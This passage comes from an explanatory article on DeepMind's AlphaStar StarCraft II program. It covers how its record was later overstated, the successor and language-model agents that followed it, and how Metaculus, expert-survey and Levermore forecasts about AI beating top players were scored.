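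Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, a professional who advised DeepMind, said in DeepMind's post that AlphaStar's unusual style made people question how much of the game professionals had explored. But one much-discussed habit, building extra workers, does not seem to have caught on. At the end of 2020, a commenter on the LessWrong essay looked back at 1,003 games in South Korea's main league since the demonstration and knew of none in which a player had built extra workers in case of raids.

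### How the result grew in the retelling

AlphaStar never played a final match to settle whether it could beat the best players, and some later accounts have made its record sound better than it was. Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup* (2026) says AlphaStar "could beat the world's best human players". That is true of individual games, if the reports from BlizzCon are right, but the sentence groups AlphaStar with AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol in a formal match.

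Some research papers also overstate AlphaStar's record. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) says that AlphaStar defeated professionals in "tournaments", although the games against TLO and MaNa were private test matches. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that it "dominates" one-on-one competitions, but AlphaStar never entered such a competition and lost 29 of its 90 final ladder games.

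### Programs that built on AlphaStar

Research on StarCraft II continued after 2019, but much of it aimed to get similar results with less computation. AlphaStar's league took a lot of computation because DeepMind had to train the exploiters as well as the agents that would play. The self-play survey cites three later projects that improved the procedure. Few groups could attempt the full game. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) describes one effort in which agents trained for a week on four graphics processors could beat some of the game's built-in opponents, which is far below Grandmaster level.

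The same paper mentions two AlphaStar-style programs that used fewer resources but played only one match-up each, Terran against Terran or Zerg against Zerg. The description fits SCC and TStarBot-X, both from 2020 and listed with related research in Gwern's *'AlphaStar' directory*. SCC (StarCraft Commander) has the stronger reported results against human players. Its developers said it used about a tenth of AlphaStar's computing power and beat Grandmasters in test matches and top professionals at a live event. But mirror matches, which AlphaStar also played in January 2019, are a much narrower test than the full game.

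In *TStarBot-X*, Han and colleagues (2020) set out to explain the details that DeepMind had left out. They added new types of agent to the training league and used some hand-written rules to guide the program's choices. Their program played Zerg against people officially ranked Master or Grandmaster (Master is the league just below Grandmaster). They could not say which league the program itself belonged in, because connecting a program to the Battle.net ladder requires Blizzard's permission.

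Later programs are hard to compare with AlphaStar. DeepMind could use the ladder because Blizzard was its partner. Other developers have to invite players, who know they are facing a program and may not be typical of their league. A win over an invited Grandmaster shows that a program is strong, but it doesn't produce a rating to compare with AlphaStar's 6,275 as Protoss.

Two more projects, DI-star and ROA-Star, built on league training. DI-star is open source, and its developers released a trained Zerg agent for others to play against. ROA-Star gave its exploiters specific goals, such as using a particular strategy, and trained its agents to model what the opponent was doing during the game. This modeling addresses the failure to adapt that people had noticed in AlphaStar. ROA-Star's developers called it superhuman, but it has no ladder rating, so its level is hard to compare with AlphaStar's.

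DeepMind returned to StarCraft II with *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), as a research benchmark, not a contest with people. Its agents learned only from recorded human games. The best won 90 percent of their games against the earlier AlphaStar agent that had only imitated people, which was a large improvement. But that earlier agent had ranked above only 84 percent of players on the ladder, so beating it does not show that an agent could compete with professionals. Serral, whom DeepMind never faced in a formal match, was still winning in 2025, when he took the StarCraft II title at the Esports World Cup.

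### Language models playing StarCraft

More recent projects have instead used language models that have already learned something about StarCraft from text. In *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II*, Ma and colleagues (2023) first put questions about the game to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. Grandmaster-level players and GPT-4 graded the answers without being told which model had written them. The models answered reasonably well on the basics, but less well on the order in which buildings unlock one another and the limits on army size.

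To turn this knowledge into play, Ma and colleagues condensed what was happening in the game into short summaries, which the model used to decide what to do next. The results against people varied enormously with the opponent's level:

| Human opponent | Opponent's MMR | Games won by the language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | 5,918 | 0 of 10 |
| Grandmaster | 5,001 | 0 of 10 |
| Gold-league player | 2,556 | 5 of 10 |
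| Beginner | none | 10 of 10 |

The professional's rating was close to that of AlphaStar's Zerg agent, its weakest, on the European ladder. Four years after AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, a language-model agent was about as good as an ordinary player in the third-lowest league.

By late 2026, a language-model agent called JEV-Star had beaten Elite, the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat by getting extra resources or seeing the whole map. The first AlphaStar could usually beat Elite after training only to imitate human players, so these wins aren't evidence that JEV-Star could challenge a Grandmaster, let alone Serral.

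Two other recent tests of language models, StarSkirmish Bench and Brood War Bench, use StarCraft: Brood War, the 1998 expansion to the original game. Its units and controls differ from StarCraft II's, so scores don't translate into a level at the newer game. None of the three projects tests a system trained as AlphaStar was, so their results are not a continuation of AlphaStar's record, and a poor one doesn't mean that AI has become worse at StarCraft since 2019.

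## What forecasters predicted and how the forecasts were settled

AlphaStar beat professionals sooner than most forecasters expected. Forecasts about beating the best players are harder to settle, because DeepMind stopped before playing a formal match against any of them. The deadlines for some of these forecasts have passed. The best-known forecast was about what a laboratory could do if it tried, and people still disagree about how to score it.

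### Beating a professional

In August 2017, DeepMind and Blizzard released tools and recorded games to help researchers build StarCraft II programs. David Churchill, who had advised DeepMind on the tools and organised a leading contest for StarCraft programs, thought existing programs were mediocre. WIRED's *Google DeepMind AI Declares Galactic War on StarCraft* (2017) reports his guess that a program would take five years to beat a human. He pointed out that many experts had given a similar estimate for Go just before AlphaGo appeared.

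AlphaStar beat MaNa 16 months later. If "a human" meant a professional, Churchill's five-year guess was far too long, as he had warned it might be. If it meant a world champion, the five years ended in 2022, when the main evidence that a program could beat one was still AlphaStar's informal games against Serral.

Irpan had also expected a longer wait. *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* (2019) recalls a 2016 conversation about how soon AI would match people at everything. Irpan said that a DeepMind win over a StarCraft II professional within a year would force a serious rethink of that timeline, but predicted that it would take five to ten years. The win came in just under three years, counting from AlphaGo's first win against Lee Sedol to the January 2019 broadcast.

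On the forecasting site Metaculus, 258 people predicted when an AI would "score an impressive defeat" of a StarCraft II professional. Their median date was 8 August 2019, and the middle half of their probability ran from 29 January 2019 to 29 July 2020 (Metaculus, *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat of a professional*). Metaculus resolved the question as 24 January 2019, the day of the broadcast. That was 28 weeks before the median and five days before the middle half began, so the forecasters had put the chance of a win that early below 25 percent.

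The Metaculus community still did better than chance, with a baseline score of 22.5, where zero is the score for treating every possible date as equally likely. The date used to settle the question slightly favors the forecasters, because AlphaStar had beaten MaNa five weeks before DeepMind announced it. Metaculus counted the win despite the dispute over AlphaStar's speed and vision.

### Beating any professional

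In February 2019, Irpan made several one-year predictions, partly because forecasts about the distant future take a long time to check. One was that AlphaStar would beat any professional in a best-of-five series, with any races and on any maps, if DeepMind removed the whole-map view but added no other restrictions. If DeepMind also limited short bursts of actions, perhaps to 700 actions per minute, Irpan thought such a win was less likely but still gave it more than a 50 percent chance.

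Irpan's optimism came from a pattern in reinforcement learning. Most large projects seemed either to fail completely or to become very good once they had enough computing power. AlphaStar appeared to fit this pattern. DeepMind had needed almost three years of research to beat TLO, but only about another week of training to beat MaNa. Irpan also saw no reason why the method wouldn't work for other races and maps, and expected DeepMind to fix the weakness that MaNa had exploited with his flying transport.

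The method worked for all three races and on several maps. But DeepMind tightened the limits on speed, so the condition for Irpan's more confident prediction was never met, and we can't call that prediction right or wrong. In November 2019, Irpan lowered the probability of the other prediction from about 55 percent to about 45 percent, assuming DeepMind was still working on AlphaStar.

The deadline passed in February 2020 without a best-of-five series against a top professional. That doesn't strictly make the prediction false, because it was about what AlphaStar would be able to do. But in the final ladder test, about 60 players in Europe alone ranked above AlphaStar's best agent. A program at that level might sometimes beat any given professional, but it would be unlikely to win a series against every one of them, so "false" is the better answer.

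When Blizzard announced the ladder test in July 2019, Irpan made a bolder prediction, expecting AlphaStar to "beat everyone in blind games by this point". AlphaStar Final lost nearly a third of its games, and Irpan called the prediction "decidedly wrong". Irpan had read too much into the announcement, assuming that the test was a formality because DeepMind usually publicises a project only when it is very confident of the result. Irpan later suspected that DeepMind had disclosed the test partly for legal reasons.

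Korzekwa ran a small survey that year with a stricter condition. Respondents estimated how long it would take for someone to publicly demonstrate an agent that saw only the screen, had human speed and reactions, and was "very clearly better than the best humans". Across 20 usable responses, the median was two years and the average, weighted by expertise, was a little under four. The respondents were not specialists, and on average they rated their own expertise at just under 5 out of 10 in both StarCraft II and AI. Five of the original respondents had some connection with AI Impacts.

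Both dates have passed, and no one has shown such an agent. About two years later, a reader pointed this out in the comments on Korzekwa's article and suggested that DeepMind might have stopped work. Another replied that, as far as they knew, nobody had worked on StarCraft II programs since the ladder test, but the developers of SCC and TStarBot-X had both reported results in 2020. The commenters had still found a real problem with such forecasts, since getting the date right means predicting both how hard the task is and whether anyone will spend the money to finish it.

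### The Metaculus question about the top ten

On 17 November 2019, a Metaculus user called SynthBioWpnsKill1GHum2050 opened a harder question, *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?* (2019). 154 forecasters answered it before it closed on 30 November 2023. On 12 December, Metaculus resolved it as later than the closing date, which the community was also forecasting by then.

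An AI had probably already beaten a top-ten player when the question opened. About two weeks earlier, at BlizzCon, AlphaStar had reportedly won four games against Serral, who had just reached the semifinals of the world championship and was very probably in the top ten by any reasonable ranking. Forecasters were predicting another such win, or a more formal one, at a time when the strongest program had almost stopped playing.

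The resolution shows that four years passed without a win that Metaculus accepted. SCC's reported wins over top professionals in 2020 did not change the outcome. Since DeepMind never arranged another match, the result reflects how little anyone tried more than what AI could have done.

### The 2016 expert survey

The most widely cited forecast comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) and is older than all of these except Irpan's first guess. In May and June 2016, the researchers contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. The survey included 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, and each respondent saw only a few. Twenty-four respondents gave forecasts for StarCraft.

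The StarCraft milestone was for an AI to beat the best human StarCraft II players at least half the time, "given a video of the screen". Respondents estimated when this would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. They were to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the answers in detail. Some respondents named the number of years until the milestone had a given chance of being feasible. Their medians were:

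- a 10 percent chance within two years, by mid-2018
- a 50 percent chance within five years, by mid-2021
- a 90 percent chance within ten years, by mid-2026

Other respondents gave probabilities for fixed periods. Their medians were 70 percent within ten years, 90 percent within 20 and 99 percent within 50. So the forecast chance by mid-2026 was either 90 or 70 percent, depending on how the researchers asked the question. Grace and colleagues combined the two groups by fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves, which gave a 50 percent chance within six years, by 2022. If the 24 respondents were split about evenly, each set of medians comes from only about a dozen people.

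AlphaStar did not meet the milestone as worded, because it received lists of units and their properties instead of video. Before the five-year mark, Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *Atari early* that AI seemed close to the StarCraft milestone, but that to Grace's knowledge the prediction "hasn't been exactly resolved as stated".

### The same milestone in 2022

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording. *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander's essay comparing the two surveys, gives 2025 as the new median date for StarCraft. That date has also passed without a public demonstration.

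Alexander lists the 2016 median as 2020, which appears to be a mistake. Five years from mid-2016 is 2021, the date he gives for three other milestones with five-year medians. The gap between the two surveys' StarCraft dates is therefore four years, not the five in his table.

Alexander suspected that many researchers had no real model of when AI would reach a milestone and just picked a delay that sounded reasonable. If they had all done so, the predicted date for StarCraft would have moved by six years between the surveys, which were six years apart, but it moved by only four. Researchers also had a good reason to push the date back, since the leading project had stopped in the meantime.

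The 2022 answers deserve little weight in any case. Respondents gave a median of 2027 for a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker, although Alexander and his fellow judges agreed that the program Pluribus had reached that level in 2019. If the respondents missed such a well-known result, they may not have followed StarCraft closely either.

### How Levermore scored StarCraft

In February 2023, Patrick Levermore of the research group Rethink Priorities checked the 2016 forecasts against what AI had done. Nobody can directly observe what a laboratory could have built, so he counted a milestone as feasible only if someone had publicly achieved it. The definition of feasible allowed for a year of work, so he compared the forecasts for five and a half years with achievements up to February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey.

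Levermore at first counted StarCraft as achieved. Alexander, who was working on his own assessment, objected that AlphaStar could beat 99.8 percent of players but not the champions, and that he knew of no progress since. He said a year of concerted effort might change this but considered that speculative. Levermore agreed that "the best" should mean the very best players, not professionals in general, and changed his answer to false.

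Part of Levermore's reasoning doesn't match the record. He wrote that AlphaStar had reached a top-20 score but had beaten Serral only two-thirds of the time, with heavy restrictions on Serral. AlphaStar reportedly won 4–1 at BlizzCon, or 80 percent of the games. Adding the earlier game that Serral reportedly won would make it four out of six, but Levermore did not explain his figure. The restrictions were on AlphaStar, though Serral had the disadvantages of borrowed equipment and no time to warm up. AlphaStar's best ladder rating placed it around 60th in Europe, not in the top 20.

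The corrected score of the Serral games supports "true" more than Levermore realised, because the milestone required winning only half the time. But these were five informal games against one player, and AlphaStar was not playing from video. Levermore thought a program could train on other data but had to rely on the video while playing, so by his rule "false" is the right answer.

### Feasible but not demonstrated

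But Levermore's rule is stricter than the survey's. Another forum member thought one could reasonably score the StarCraft forecast either way. AlphaStar's developers had deliberately slowed it down, and the survey's wording included no speed limit. This person expected a program without a speed limit to beat the best players, and saw no particular reason a laboratory couldn't add an image-recognition system to turn the video into the information AlphaStar needed.

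The point about video is fairly convincing. DeepMind had already trained programs to play Atari games from screen images, and a commenter on Korzekwa's article expected the same approach to work for StarCraft with more computing power. The point about speed is less certain. Removing the cap on actions had made the agent weaker in DeepMind's simplified test, but it was playing other programs there, and the fast version from December 2018 had beaten MaNa 5–0. A laboratory trying to meet the milestone could also have tested several caps and kept whichever worked best against people.

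Levermore accepted that his rule was conservative. A reader asked him how many of the missing milestones laboratories could have reached with a year's effort. Levermore named four, not including StarCraft, and guessed there was a 40 to 50 percent chance that they would have reached two of them.

A public win over the best players would prove that the task was feasible, but the lack of one is weak evidence that it wasn't if nobody is trying. It's unclear whether the task was feasible by mid-2021, the five-year mark. AlphaStar had won games against Serral by then, but it had obvious weaknesses that another year's work may or may not have fixed. By mid-2026, "feasible" seems more likely than not, because the leading laboratories had far more computing power and several more years of research. This is a judgement about an experiment that no one has run, and Levermore's rule was meant to avoid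 relying on such judgements.

### What StarCraft does to the experts' score

Levermore measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25. The table shows what StarCraft would add, before averaging, at each mark in the 2016 survey:

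| Forecast | Probability | If true | If false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible by mid-2018 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Feasible by mid-2021 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Feasible by mid-2026 | 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Feasible by mid-2026, from the group given fixed periods | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |

Levermore rounded each forecast down to the last mark that had passed, so he scored StarCraft at 50 percent, and changing its outcome from true to false did not affect the experts' score. The overall score worsened from 0.19 to 0.21 in the same revision because he also changed a milestone about explaining a program's moves in computer games from false to true. The experts had given that milestone 10 percent, so its contribution rose from 0.01 to 0.81. Spread over 32 milestones, the extra 0.80 adds 0.025 to the average.

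The rounding also loses some information. A straight line between the five-year and ten-year marks would put the probability at five and a half years at 54 percent, and StarCraft would add 0.21 if true and 0.29 if false. If the experts had expected every milestone to take 20 percent longer, their 50 percent mark for StarCraft would have come at six years, just too late to count, and Levermore's method would have scored them at 10 percent and added only 0.01 for a false result.

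The ten-year mark passed in mid-2026, and the answer now matters much more. The 90 percent forecast adds a penalty of 0.01 to the experts' score if StarCraft was feasible by then and 0.81 if it wasn't, which is more than three times what a 50 percent guess would add. Someone who thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it was feasible should expect a penalty of 0.17 (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81).

The forecast has no final answer yet under Levermore's rule, which allows a further year for a laboratory to do the work. If a program playing from video beats the best players by mid-2027, it will still count as having been feasible in mid-2026. If none does, the forecast will count as false, even if the only reason is that no laboratory tried.
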